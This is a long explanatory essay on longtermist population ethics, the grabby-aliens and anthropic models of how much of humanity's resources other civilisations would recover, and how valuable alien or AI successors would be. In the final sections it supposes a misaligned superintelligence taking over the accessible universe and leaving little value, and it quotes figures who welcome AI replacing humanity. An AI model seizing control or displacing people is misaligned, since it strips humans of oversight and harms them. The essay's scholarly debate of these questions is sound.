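The background population doesn't have to include aliens. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year for 66 million years. If all vertebrates count, there have been at least 5 × 10²⁰ over the past 500 million years. Even if we give the mammals less weight than humans because of their short lives and small brains, their total is still about 10¹³, or a thousand times the present human population.

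Tarsney and Thomas illustrate how much this matters by asking how much welfare the present generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe slightly less likely. They assume 10 billion people now, with an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with an average welfare of 2 if there is no catastrophe. They also set the chance of catastrophe at one half and the average welfare of the background population at 0. The table applies their results to a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk.

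| View | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | None | 0.000002% |
| Average view | 10¹³ | 0.004% |
| Average view | 10²⁰ | About 20% |
| Critical-level view | Any size | 20% |

On the average view, a background population of 10²⁰ makes humanity's future about ten million times as important, relative to present welfare, as it would be without a background population. Such a population could consist of past vertebrates, or of a thousand alien civilisations as large as ours might become.

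This is compatible with Kahane's claim that other civilisations would make us less significant. A large background population makes humanity's future a smaller part of everything, but it reduces the effect of helping people now by much more, because there are so few of them. To set priorities, we have to compare the things we could do, and we can't learn which of them does more good from the fact that our share of the universe's total value is small.

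Several other non-additive views behave similarly. On variable-value views, each extra life adds less value than the one before, and with a large enough background population they also approach a critical-level view. Many views that treat inequality as bad in itself come to resemble prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives more weight to gains for the worse off.

An exception is a view that gives people less weight the higher they rank in well-being. On this view, adding one excellent life to a world where enough beings have slightly better lives can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives would make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems crazy to them.

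Even with a large background population, whether saving humanity is good on the average view depends on how well other beings live. If most of them are small animals that die young, their average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative, so happy humans would raise the average. If most of them belong to advanced alien civilisations, their average welfare could be very high or very low. If aliens are typically happier than humans will ever be, the average view implies that a flourishing human future makes things worse.

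Many of these aliens may live beyond the accessible universe. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach. If civilisations are spread evenly, more than 99% are out of reach. On the total view we can ignore them, but on the average view they still affect whether adding humans raises or lowers the average.

Someone who holds the average view could count only beings in the part of the future that their own choices might affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people who do this can work against each other even when they share the same values and information. Suppose Anna must create either one person now with a welfare of 0 or one person later with a welfare of −1. At that later time, Ben must create either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. Each wants the highest average welfare among the people in their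 own future.

If Anna creates the person with a welfare of 0, that person will be in Ben's past, so Ben will ignore them and create the one person with a welfare of 6. The average will then be 3 from Anna's point of view. If she creates the person with a welfare of −1 instead, Ben will have to include that person in his average. He will then create the three people with a welfare of 5, because that gives an average of 3.5, while creating the one person with a welfare of 6 gives only 2.5. Anna prefers 3.5 to 3, so she creates the person with a welfare of −1. But if she had created the person with a welfare of 0 and Ben had still created the three people with a welfare of 5, the average would have been higher for both of them, at 3.75 for her and 5 for him.

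## How much other civilisations would use if humanity vanished

The net loss from human extinction depends partly on r, the share of humanity's resources that other civilisations would recover. r does not measure whether they would do anything good with those resources. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so every estimate of r comes from a model.

How much of humanity's share other civilisations would use depends on how many of them expand into space, when they start, how fast they travel, and whether the first to reach a galaxy can keep it. Civilisations that stay at home would use none of that share, however many there are.

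The share of humanity's galaxies that others would use if humanity vanished depends on how many other civilisations would reach each galaxy. Suppose that expanding civilisations reach galaxies at random, that humanity is as likely as any of them to arrive first, and that the first to arrive keeps the galaxy. If an average of one other civilisation would eventually reach each galaxy, the chance that none reaches a given galaxy is e⁻¹, or 37%. Humanity would settle all of those galaxies and reach some of the others first, for a total of 63% of all galaxies. Without humanity, other civilisations would use all of that 63% except the 37% that none of them reaches, which is (63 − 37) / 63, or about 42%, of humanity's galaxies.

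| Other civilisations that would reach each galaxy, on average | Galaxies no other civilisation would reach | Galaxies humanity would settle | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 43% | 69% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% | 97% |

The recovered share, r, rises from 5% to 97% when the number of civilisations increases only fiftyfold. Estimates of how common civilisations are differ by far more than a factor of fifty, so most of them imply that r is close to 0 or 1.

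If we don't know which row we are in, we can't simply average the last column, because humanity would use far more resources in some rows than in others. Suppose there is an even chance that we are alone and would use 100 units, or that space is crowded and we would use only 5, all of which others would use if we vanished. On average, humanity would use 52.5 units and others would recover 2.5, or about 5%, even though there is a 50% chance that they would recover everything we would have used.

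### What an empty sky tells us

The observable universe contains roughly 10²² stars, yet we see no sign of anyone else living around them. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Researchers used to estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as the fraction of planets where life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this method treats very uncertain quantities as if we knew them.

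Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10²⁰ suitable planets, and that the chance of a civilisation arising on each is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10³⁰. The expected number of civilisations is 5 × 10¹⁸, which makes it seem baffling that we see no others, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced best guesses with ranges that reflected the scientific uncertainty, they found a substantial probability that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life.

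That makes a low r quite plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Even if we are alone today, another civilisation could arise in the next few billion years and reach many of the galaxies we would have settled.

An empty sky is also weaker evidence than it seems if civilisations expand quickly. If one started a billion light years away and spread at 80% of the speed of light, its light would take a billion years to reach Earth and its probes would take 1.25 billion, ignoring the expansion of space. People on Earth could therefore see it coming for only 250 million years. At 99%, they would have about 10 million years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might expand without visibly changing the galaxies they occupy. On that argument, the empty sky shows that conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but quiet ones could still exist.

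### Whether humanity is early

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from when humanity appeared rather than from observations of the sky. They assume that evolution must complete several hard steps to produce a civilisation, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

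Hanson and his co-authors estimate the number of steps from Earth's history. On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps divide the habitable period into roughly equal parts. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life can survive here for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests around four steps. Life first appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They take six as a middle estimate and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

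About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should arise long after ours. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be among the earliest 11% or so of civilisations if advanced life requires six hard steps.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations set a deadline for others to appear. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the region it holds, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Civilisations like ours can't arise inside such a region, so any that find empty space around them must have arisen before it was filled. The model needs only the number of hard steps, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and the speed at which they spread. Hanson and colleagues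 estimate the rate by treating our current date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation, and infer that such civilisations spread fast because we can't see any.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper doesn't calculate a recovered share, but it would be close to 1, because these civilisations expand until they meet one another and so would take the space our descendants would have occupied.

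Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, could not reproduce this result. The date we appeared is also unsurprising if planets around small, long-lived stars never produce advanced life, because then there aren't many later civilisations to make us look early. Allowing for both explanations, and using the same general approach to typicality, Cook found about an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. He also thinks Hanson's group switched comparisons partway through, using planets like Earth to estimate the number of hard steps but civilisations on every sort of planet to judge whether we are early.

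Hanson and his co-authors replied to the first point that people who rule out small stars usually cite ways in which their planets differ from Earth, such as having one side always facing the star. These differences matter only if advanced life has to follow a path like ours, they argued, and may not matter much on a planet covered by ocean. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years and kept broad starting assumptions about everything else, the chance of being alone fell to 59%. It fell to 40% when he used only the fact that no grabby civilisation has reached us, without assuming that we would have noticed a distant one.

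Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds*, considers whether violent events in space made the early universe too dangerous for life. Such danger could leave more civilisations today, because early civilisations would otherwise have expanded and taken over places where later ones could have arisen. If the danger held everyone back until recently, our own late arrival is compatible with many others starting at about the same time.

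### What to infer from our own existence

The highest estimates of r rely on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what we should conclude from the fact that we exist. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person in a room if the coin lands heads, and a thousand identical people, each in an identical room, if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms and have to guess how the coin landed.

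Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who might have existed. There are a thousand such people under tails for every one under heads, so you should consider tails a thousand times as likely as heads. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you had been picked at random from the people who actually exist. Someone with your experiences would wake up however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 50% if there are no other people to consider.

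Your decision theory can have the same effect without changing any probabilities. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by what you should expect if you learned you had taken them. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one.

Suppose each room also has a button. Each press takes £2 from a charity if the coin landed heads and gives the charity £1 if it landed tails. A causal decision theorist who thinks tails is 50% likely expects a press to cost the charity 50p, so she doesn't press. An evidential decision theorist reasons that identical people in identical rooms will all do the same thing. If she presses, the charity loses £2 under heads but gains £1,000 under tails, an average gain of £499.

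A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA will also press the button, because he is almost sure the coin landed tails. So either SIA or evidential decision theory is enough to make the thousand copies count, and using both would count them twice.

The universe may be large enough to contain exact copies of us. Cook cites an estimate that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away, vastly farther than anything could travel. If civilisations arise easily, there are more copies of us in any sufficiently large volume.

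In the earlier example, we have an even chance of being alone with 100 units or crowded with 5. If there are a thousand times as many copies of us when space is crowded, the first possibility contributes 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the second contributes 0.5 × 1,000 × 5 = 2,500. Others would then recover 2,500 of the total of 2,550, so the recovered share rises from 5% to 98% even though the astronomical assumptions are the same.

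Many people distrust SIA because it lets us become almost certain about the universe without looking at it. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and one implies a trillion times as many people like us, SIA favours that theory by a trillion to one. The evidential route avoids this, but it requires us to credit our choices with what happens in regions we can never affect. The total-value measure leaves those regions out, so someone who adopts it because they care about what they cause has a reason to resist the evidential route.

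### Finnveden's 70% and 64%

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) was the first of these papers to calculate how much other civilisations would recover if humanity vanished. Finnveden favours anthropic decision theory, which keeps the probabilities SSA gives but has us choose as if we were deciding for all our copies at once. This leads to the same choices as SIA for someone who wants to maximise total value.

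He begins with f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able to settle other galaxies. He calculates that about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets were early enough and close enough for probes sent from them to have reached the Milky Way by now. He assumes that none sent any. The probability of this is (1 − f) raised to the power of 1.74 × 10¹⁶. The number of copies of us rises in proportion to f. The table multiplies the two, starting from the assumption that each value of f is equally likely.

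| Fraction of planets that produce an expanding civilisation | Chance that none has reached our galaxy | Relative number of copies of us | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | Nearly 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 84% | 1,000 | 840 |
| 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 37% | 5,700 | 2,100 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000003% | 100,000 | 0.003 |

The weight is greatest where civilisations are about as common as they can be while we would still not expect to have met one, which is why anthropic arguments give such specific answers. Finnveden deliberately started with a pessimistic guess that life typically begins on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰, but gave it an enormous margin of error. Changing that guess to one origin of life per planet barely moved the median value of f, from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

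He then simulated the spread of civilisations from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it. He scattered 100,000 points through a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, let civilisations appear among them at random, and had each expand at 80% of the speed of light and keep whatever it reached first. On average, civilisations from Earth got 5% of the region they could reach. Other civilisations would have claimed the other 95% before ours arrived. That 95% doesn't count towards the recovered share, because humanity would never have used it.

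In Finnveden's main simulation, other civilisations would eventually take 64% of humanity's 5% if humanity vanished, and 36% of it would stay empty. Riché later used these numbers. The summary at the top of Finnveden's post instead gives "around 70 %" and 30% for the same quantities, without explaining the difference. He may have rounded loosely, or he may have allowed for variations of the simulation in which planets form later. Those variations give higher results, and he thinks anthropic reasoning favours them.

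With f at its median, civilisations from Earth would get only 0.5% of their reachable region, and others would take nearly all of that space if humanity vanished. The overall share is lower because Finnveden averages over many values of f, including those where civilisations are rarer. In those cases, humanity gets much more space, and much more of it would otherwise stay empty. These cases have less weight per galaxy but contain many more of humanity's galaxies.

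Changing the details affected the result less than one might expect. If probes can refuel and accelerate along the way, their speed makes no difference. Civilisations with probes ten times as fast could cover a thousand times the volume, but the fact that we haven't met any would then imply that they are a thousand times rarer. If probes start at 80% of the speed of light and coast, the share other civilisations would use falls to 51%. The most extreme timings tested gave 49%, with planets and civilisations forming early, and 81%, with both forming late.

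In the comments, Finnveden said he put little trust in his exact distribution for f, but thought other civilisations would probably recover between 30% and 95%. He worried mainly that travel between galaxies might be impossible, and that life might have become common much more suddenly than he had assumed. He also left out cases where almost no civilisation ever expands. SIA gives a lot of weight to such cases, since life could then be common everywhere without anyone reaching us. He thought we could ignore them when choosing what to do, because humanity wouldn't get far in them either.

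One commenter pointed out that SIA favours theories that contain more copies of us, regardless of how many aliens they contain. If life always arises on planets almost exactly like Earth and never arises elsewhere, there are twice as many copies of us as if every planet had a 50% chance of life. SIA therefore favours the first theory by two to one, even though it implies a much emptier universe. Finnveden accepts that our existence mainly supports life arising in roughly the way ours did. But before taking our existence into account, he sees no reason to think our route to civilisation is special, so whatever makes it more likely should usually make other routes more likely too.

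### Cook's model and Riché's 84%

Cook's model has more variables than Finnveden's, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable and how dangerous the early universe was. He chose his middle set of starting assumptions to resemble those of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who, by his account, gave a 38% chance that there is less than one civilisation in the observable universe. He then updated these assumptions in several ways.

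He calculated that the chance we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% on SIA, and 85% on SSA if we are compared with people in other civilisations that had not yet expanded. He also calculated how much weight someone who chooses for all their copies at once should give each possibility. If they want to maximise total welfare, the possibility that we are alone gets 0.2% of the weight. If they want to maximise average welfare, it gets 89%, because a crowded universe contains more copies of us but also many more people whose lives our choices don't affect. So r depends on what we value, even once we have settled on a decision theory.

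In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) used both models to test what he calls the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, that most of the resources humanity could have had will go to some spacefaring civilisation whether or not humanity creates one. He didn't run a new simulation. His conservative estimate, that other civilisations would use 64% of those resources, is Finnveden's result. His best guess is 84%, because he measured areas in pixels on one of Cook's graphs and found that about 16% would go unused without us.

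| How to weight the possibilities | From Finnveden's model | From Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| By humanity's resources, ignoring copies | Probably below 1% | Probably below 50% |
| By the number of exact copies, as on SIA | Not calculated | 90% |
| By exact copies and the resources each would have | 64% | 84% |

Counting copies alone gives a higher figure than counting copies and resources because each civilisation gets few resources in the most crowded universes. In the world that best fits SIA in Cook's simulations, about 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth gets about 0.1% of the region it could reach. A total utilitarian choosing for all their copies should give a lot of weight to a world with only about 150 such civilisations in the same volume, where Earth's gets 31% of the region it could reach.

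Riché concludes that the hypothesis is mostly incorrect for someone who cares only about what they cause. But the first row of the table leaves out both SIA and evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA would still get a result close to the bottom row, just as he pressed the button in the example.

The figures in the first row are also upper limits rather than estimates. Riché took them from the chance, before counting copies, that civilisations are rare, which was 99% in Finnveden's model and 50% in Cook's. The 99% reflects a pessimistic guess, which Finnveden adopted to show that anthropic reasoning could overcome it, so it isn't good evidence that we are alone. A 50% chance of a crowded universe can imply a recovered share far below 50%, because humanity would get much less of a crowded universe than of an empty one.

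Riché thinks 84% may be too low for people who count copies. An exact copy of us has to see an empty sky, which limits how many there can be when space is crowded. If our choices are also evidence about what similar but not identical beings will do, crowded universes matter even more, because some of those beings would have neighbours. He also suggests that someone unsure which decision theory is right should mostly act on the evidential one, because much more is at stake under that theory. But this assumes we can compare stakes across the two theories, and he admits the argument isn't rigorous. Someone who instead averaged 5% and 84% equally would get a recovered share of about 45%.

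The 64% and 84% figures don't independently confirm each other. Both come from models in which civilisations take whatever they can reach. Both also start from the fact that we haven't met another civilisation, and multiply by the number of our copies.

### Another species on Earth, and what latecomers would find

None of these figures includes a new intelligent species from Earth, which Riché notes may stay habitable for another one to two billion years. Vasco Grilo assumed an average delay of 132 million years for such a species. At the rate Ord estimates, less than 3% of the accessible galaxies would become unreachable in that time.

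Suppose, for illustration, that Earth has a 30% chance of producing such a species after a pandemic kills everyone. If aliens alone would recover 5%, this chance raises the recovered share to about 33%, but if they would recover 84%, it raises the share only to about 89%. For someone who rejects the anthropic arguments, the most important potential replacements for humanity may therefore be descendants of animals alive today.

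The chance that another intelligent species evolves in time could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Grilo's figures imply that it is almost certain, but it becomes unlikely if evolution has to repeat even one hard step. For example, a step that takes 100 billion years on average has only about a 1% chance of happening in the next 1.1 billion years. In case C, the misaligned AI could keep the recovered share at zero even if another intelligent species would otherwise have evolved.

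Aliens might have to come from much farther away. Riché guesses that they could reach humanity's galaxies from almost immediately to 40 billion years or more after humanity would have. Stars like the Sun burn out in about 10 billion years, though small red ones can last for trillions. He puts the average loss from this delay at about 6%, which reduces his 84% to 79%. The loss is small partly because he gives a 50% chance that most usable energy lies outside stars, for example in gas or dark matter. Stars also turn very little of their mass into light, so a civilisation that could extract energy from matter in other ways would find nearly all of it still there.

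Finnveden's result also depends on first arrivals keeping what they hold. He mentions Phil Torres's worry that civilisations might attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked, and Anders Sandberg's suggestion that defenders could remove the incentive to attack by threatening to destroy everything they own. Cook modelled a war in which the winner takes the whole region and the losers get nothing. Because fighting wastes resources on average, a high chance of war makes a crowded universe less valuable to everyone in it. This shifts the weight back towards universes where we are alone, which lowers the recovered share.

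### How much observation can settle

We have seen no sign of expanding civilisations, which puts a fairly firm upper limit on how common they are. If even one Earth-like planet in 10¹⁵ had produced one, and such civilisations spread as Finnveden assumes, at least one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now. This limit would not hold if quiet civilisations were already here.

There is no comparable lower limit. We know that life and intelligence arose once, on the only planet where we could have found ourselves, and on SSA that is compatible with them arising almost nowhere else. In Finnveden's and Cook's models, copies of us supply the lower limit. Without those copies, our observations don't rule out a recovered share close to zero.

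Some discoveries could raise that limit without any anthropic argument. If we found life on Mars that had begun independently of life on Earth, it would be hard to believe that life begins on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰, although intelligence might still be extremely rare. Evidence that planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life would strengthen Hanson's argument from how early we appeared, and Cook thinks such evidence would be especially valuable to people who use SSA.

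Seeing another civilisation would tell us more, but we may have to wait. In the crowded world that best fits SIA, Cook estimates that the chance of light from an expanding civilisation first reaching Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million, and that the median wait is 1.5 billion years.

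## How good a future made by aliens or by AI would be

Other civilisations could use all the resources humanity would have used and still replace very little of the value we would have created. If humanity's contribution is H, the net loss from extinction is H × (1 − ra), where r is the share of those resources that others would use and a is the value they would create per unit of resources, with humanity's set at 1. If r is 80%, extinction destroys 20% of humanity's contribution when a is 1, 60% when a is 0.5, and all of it when a is 0.

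The relative quality of a misaligned AI is m. If the AI uses exactly the resources humanity would have used, and nobody else can take them, the net loss is H × (1 − m). In case C, m is 0, but some people think a real AI would do much better.

Both a and m compare expected values. Suppose humanity and an alien civilisation are each equally likely to create 1 or 10 units of value per galaxy, independently. The expected value is 5.5 for both, so a is 1, even though there is a 50% chance that one does ten times as well as the other.

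### Soares's odds

Nobody has a tested model of either number, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies dangers from AI, has published guesses. Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, sort futures into seven outcomes and give Soares's odds for each in four scenarios. Soares calls the odds off-the-cuff and unstable, and they don't come from a quantitative model.

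In one scenario, humans build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and succeed in aiming it at what we would ideally want. In another, humans somehow neither develop advanced AI nor radically enhance their own intelligence. In a third, a random alien species arrives tomorrow, takes over everything we could have reached, and uses it for its own goals. In the last, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

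The table gives the odds, followed by the percentages they imply. "~0" means more than 0 but less than 0.5%.

| Outcome | Meaning | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 1 (nearly 100%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 1 (1%) | ~0 |
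| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | ~0 | 7 (21%) | 40 (43%) | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty region, with plenty of conscious experience | ~0 | 5 (15%) | 20 (22%) | 1 (10%) |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | ~0 | 14 (42%) | 25 (27%) | 9 (90%) |
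| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region | ~0 | 1 (3%) | 5 (5%) | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

Humans without superintelligence do poorly in the table mainly because Soares expects someone else to overpower them. He gives a 50% chance that aliens eventually take over, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. His odds imply an 82% chance of one of the two utopias if humans keep control, compared with about 2% if aliens take over.

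To turn the alien odds into a value for a, we have to decide how much each outcome is worth. If Strong Utopia is worth 1, Weak Utopia 0.1, Pretty Good 0.01, either kind of Meh 0, and Weak Dystopia −0.01, the aliens' expected value is about 0.016, and most of that comes from their 1% chance of Strong Utopia. If the same outcomes are instead worth 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, it is about 0.21. Soares suspects that value drops by a large factor from humans at their best to aliens, and again from aliens to misaligned AI, which fits the smaller number better.

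These figures equal a only if humanity would otherwise achieve Strong Utopia. If we expect humanity to do worse than that, the aliens' relative quality is higher. On the first set of values, for example, humans who kept control without superintelligence would have an expected value of about 0.21, so the aliens' quality relative to theirs is about 0.08 instead of 0.016.

Misaligned AI scores 0 on both sets of values because almost all its probability is on the two Meh outcomes. But with rounding, a 0.4% chance of Strong Utopia would appear in the table as "~0", and it would be worth 0.004, a quarter of what the aliens achieve on the first set of values. The probabilities are too rough to show whether m is zero or only very small.

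The odds in the alien column also apply only if the aliens solved their own alignment problem. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and such an AI could take over our empty galaxies in their place. If one newcomer in three is a misaligned AI, with the same odds of each outcome as one from Earth, the chance of a Pretty Good or better outcome falls from 46% to 30%, and the chance of Unconscious Meh rises from 27% to 48%.

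### Why humans might do better than aliens, and aliens better than AI

Soares thinks our concern for strangers may be partly an accident. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, couldn't work out which favours would benefit them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Species with a different history might never have come to care about strangers. He guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly.

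He also thinks a good future has to meet many separate requirements, so a species that shares some of our values could still miss most of what matters. For example, aliens might love complex music but see nothing wrong with torture, or look after their own kind and exterminate everyone else.

Aliens would come from a process like the one that made us. Evolution would have shaped their goals around leaving descendants, and they probably had to live in societies. AI developers instead choose training tasks that seem to require intelligence, and Soares thinks the resulting goals are less likely to overlap with ours. He expects a misaligned AI to fill space with something simple and repetitive, such as tiny molecular shapes.

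This overlap could also make aliens worse than AI. A species that cares about pleasure and pain can create vast amounts of either, while an AI that cares only about molecular shapes may create neither. Soares guesses that the overlap helps on balance, but humans are the only intelligent species he can judge from, and some humans are sadists.

Soares ranks humans above aliens, though he says he wants a strange future full of different minds. To the worry that this is parochial, he replies that cosmopolitanism, or concern for every kind of being, is itself a human value that other species may not share. It doesn't require us to average the preferences of every mind that exists.

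He illustrates this with ant-people who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a species that has not yet developed advanced technology. Someone who cares about both species should try to protect the Fuzzies, even if the ant-people see no reason to. A galaxy run by the ant-people could therefore be much worse than one run by humans, even by a standard that gives full weight to the ant-people's own welfare.

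Soares would like humanity to meet aliens, even though sharing the universe would leave us with fewer galaxies, because he thinks much of the value would come from the two civilisations getting to know each other. One reader objected that a humanity with every galaxy to itself could get the same benefits, with more choice, by simulating evolution and giving a share of the galaxies to the aliens it liked best.

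A reader also suggested that civilisations with very different values could gain a lot from trade. Humans might agree to build their computers in a shape that the aliens like, and in return unconscious aliens might run their machines in a way that produces happy, conscious minds. Each side would give up something it hardly cares about. If such trades are possible, human extinction also lowers the value of the galaxies that aliens would have held anyway, because no humans are left to trade with them. The 900 units that other civilisations contributed in earlier examples would then depend partly on human survival.

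### Whether humanity is unusual

Riché argues for a much higher a in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). His Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's spacefaring civilisation would create about as much expected value per unit of resources as any other, which would put a close to 1.

We know so little about how a civilisation's ancestry affects what it does over billions of years that we may have no grounds for expecting ours to do better or worse than average. Also, if only species with certain traits can spread through space, those that succeed may resemble one another much more than intelligent species in general do.

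A need to cooperate might be one such trait. Simon Knutsson suggested that a species that replaced us on Earth would have to stop fighting before it could settle space, and so might be more peaceful than we are. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and whom Riché quotes, reports this suggestion and answers that the species could also keep order through dictatorship or fierce loyalty to its own group. Such a species could cooperate well enough to settle space and still have no compassion for anyone else.

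Tomasik finds it plausible that our replacements would be less compassionate than us. They might be more compassionate if they resembled bonobos, but less so if they resembled chimpanzees, and even less if they resembled killer whales. He also points out that humans value compassion a great deal, while another species would probably value something else more. We ask which species is most compassionate partly because we are unusually compassionate ourselves.

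Humanity's record gives only mixed support for this optimism. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and, in part, to other animals. But they have committed genocide and greatly expanded factory farming, and they show more planned aggression than other primates. He concludes that arguments on either side are speculative, because we have only one species to learn from.

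The argument from ignorance is strongest if the standard of value doesn't favour us. If a good future means plenty of happiness, we may have little idea which species would create more of it. But if it means whatever we would want after careful reflection, the standard comes from human brains, and our descendants are more likely to meet it. In another passage that Riché quotes, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that we should therefore prefer settlement by humans or their descendants to settlement by an alternative civilisation.

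Critics can also object that people alive today have some influence over humanity's future but none over what aliens do. Tyler John writes in *tylermjohn’s Quick takes* that if we built powerful AI agents with stable goals that we understood, those agents might determine what happens across the accessible universe. We would then have a predictable effect on the very long-term future.

That doesn't refute the similarity hypothesis, because other civilisations presumably also contain people who try to improve their future, and the average already includes their efforts. Suppose a typical civilisation would achieve 10% of the possible value without such efforts and 20% with them. If we do what others typically do, we also reach 20%, and a is 1. It is below 1 only if we have reason to expect that we will use our influence better than they use theirs. The objection does show that a isn't fixed,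 because the more we improve our future, the less well others would replace it.

### What an AI successor could be worth

People who find it plausible that aliens could replace us may wonder why AI could not. Some well-known figures have welcomed the idea. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. According to the *New York Times*, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life.

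Barnett (2024) argues more carefully in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He thinks a total utilitarian has no clear reason to expect less value from unaligned AIs than from humans. By unaligned AIs, he means those that don't share human preferences. This category is broader than misaligned AI, because an AI could have different preferences from ours without pursuing goals its makers would reject on reflection.

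A goal can seem pointless to us and still satisfy someone. Barnett argues that wanting a luxury watch is not obviously nobler than wanting a paperclip, and that a civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers might enjoy its work. He also doubts that AIs would want anything so strange. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having, so he expects AIs' preferences to resemble ours to some degree.

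Barnett is less impressed with humans as creators of value. Few people are total utilitarians, and most don't express a strong wish to add happy beings to the universe. Many would rather leave wild places alone than fill them with computers that run happy minds. He expects that people who controlled aligned AI would mostly use it to raise their own consumption. Any conscious machines would then exist because they were efficient to use, as they would in an economy run by unaligned AIs. On this argument, m could be close to 1 or even above it.

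Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks optimists reason as if AIs were our children. Children may surprise us, but we can usually be glad for them when they get what they want. He finds it just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create, and an automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe to maximise its profits would be a poor successor to humanity.

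A reader of Barnett's essay objected that most of the value will come from people, and perhaps AIs, who think hard about what is good and deliberately try to create it, rather than from consumption. They may need only a small share of the wealth to do this, because if most people want status symbols, such as land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the rest could buy enormous amounts of computing power cheaply and use it to run excellent lives.

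Suppose, for illustration, that resources devoted to creating good lives produce 1,000 times as much value as the same resources used for ordinary production. If humans would devote 10% to good lives, they would average 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 units of value per unit of resources. An AI civilisation that devoted 1% would average about 11, so m would be 0.11. If it devoted nothing to good lives, m would be about 0.01, even if its machines were all as conscious as ours would have been. If it devoted 10%, m would be 1.

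Barnett replied that unaligned AIs might try to create good lives at least as often as humans do, because they will know our moral concepts and humans don't set a high standard. But he admits that an AI can learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. The number of AIs in charge also seems important, because a large population with varied goals might contain a minority that cares about good lives and can buy the resources to create them. A single AI with one goal would have no such minority.

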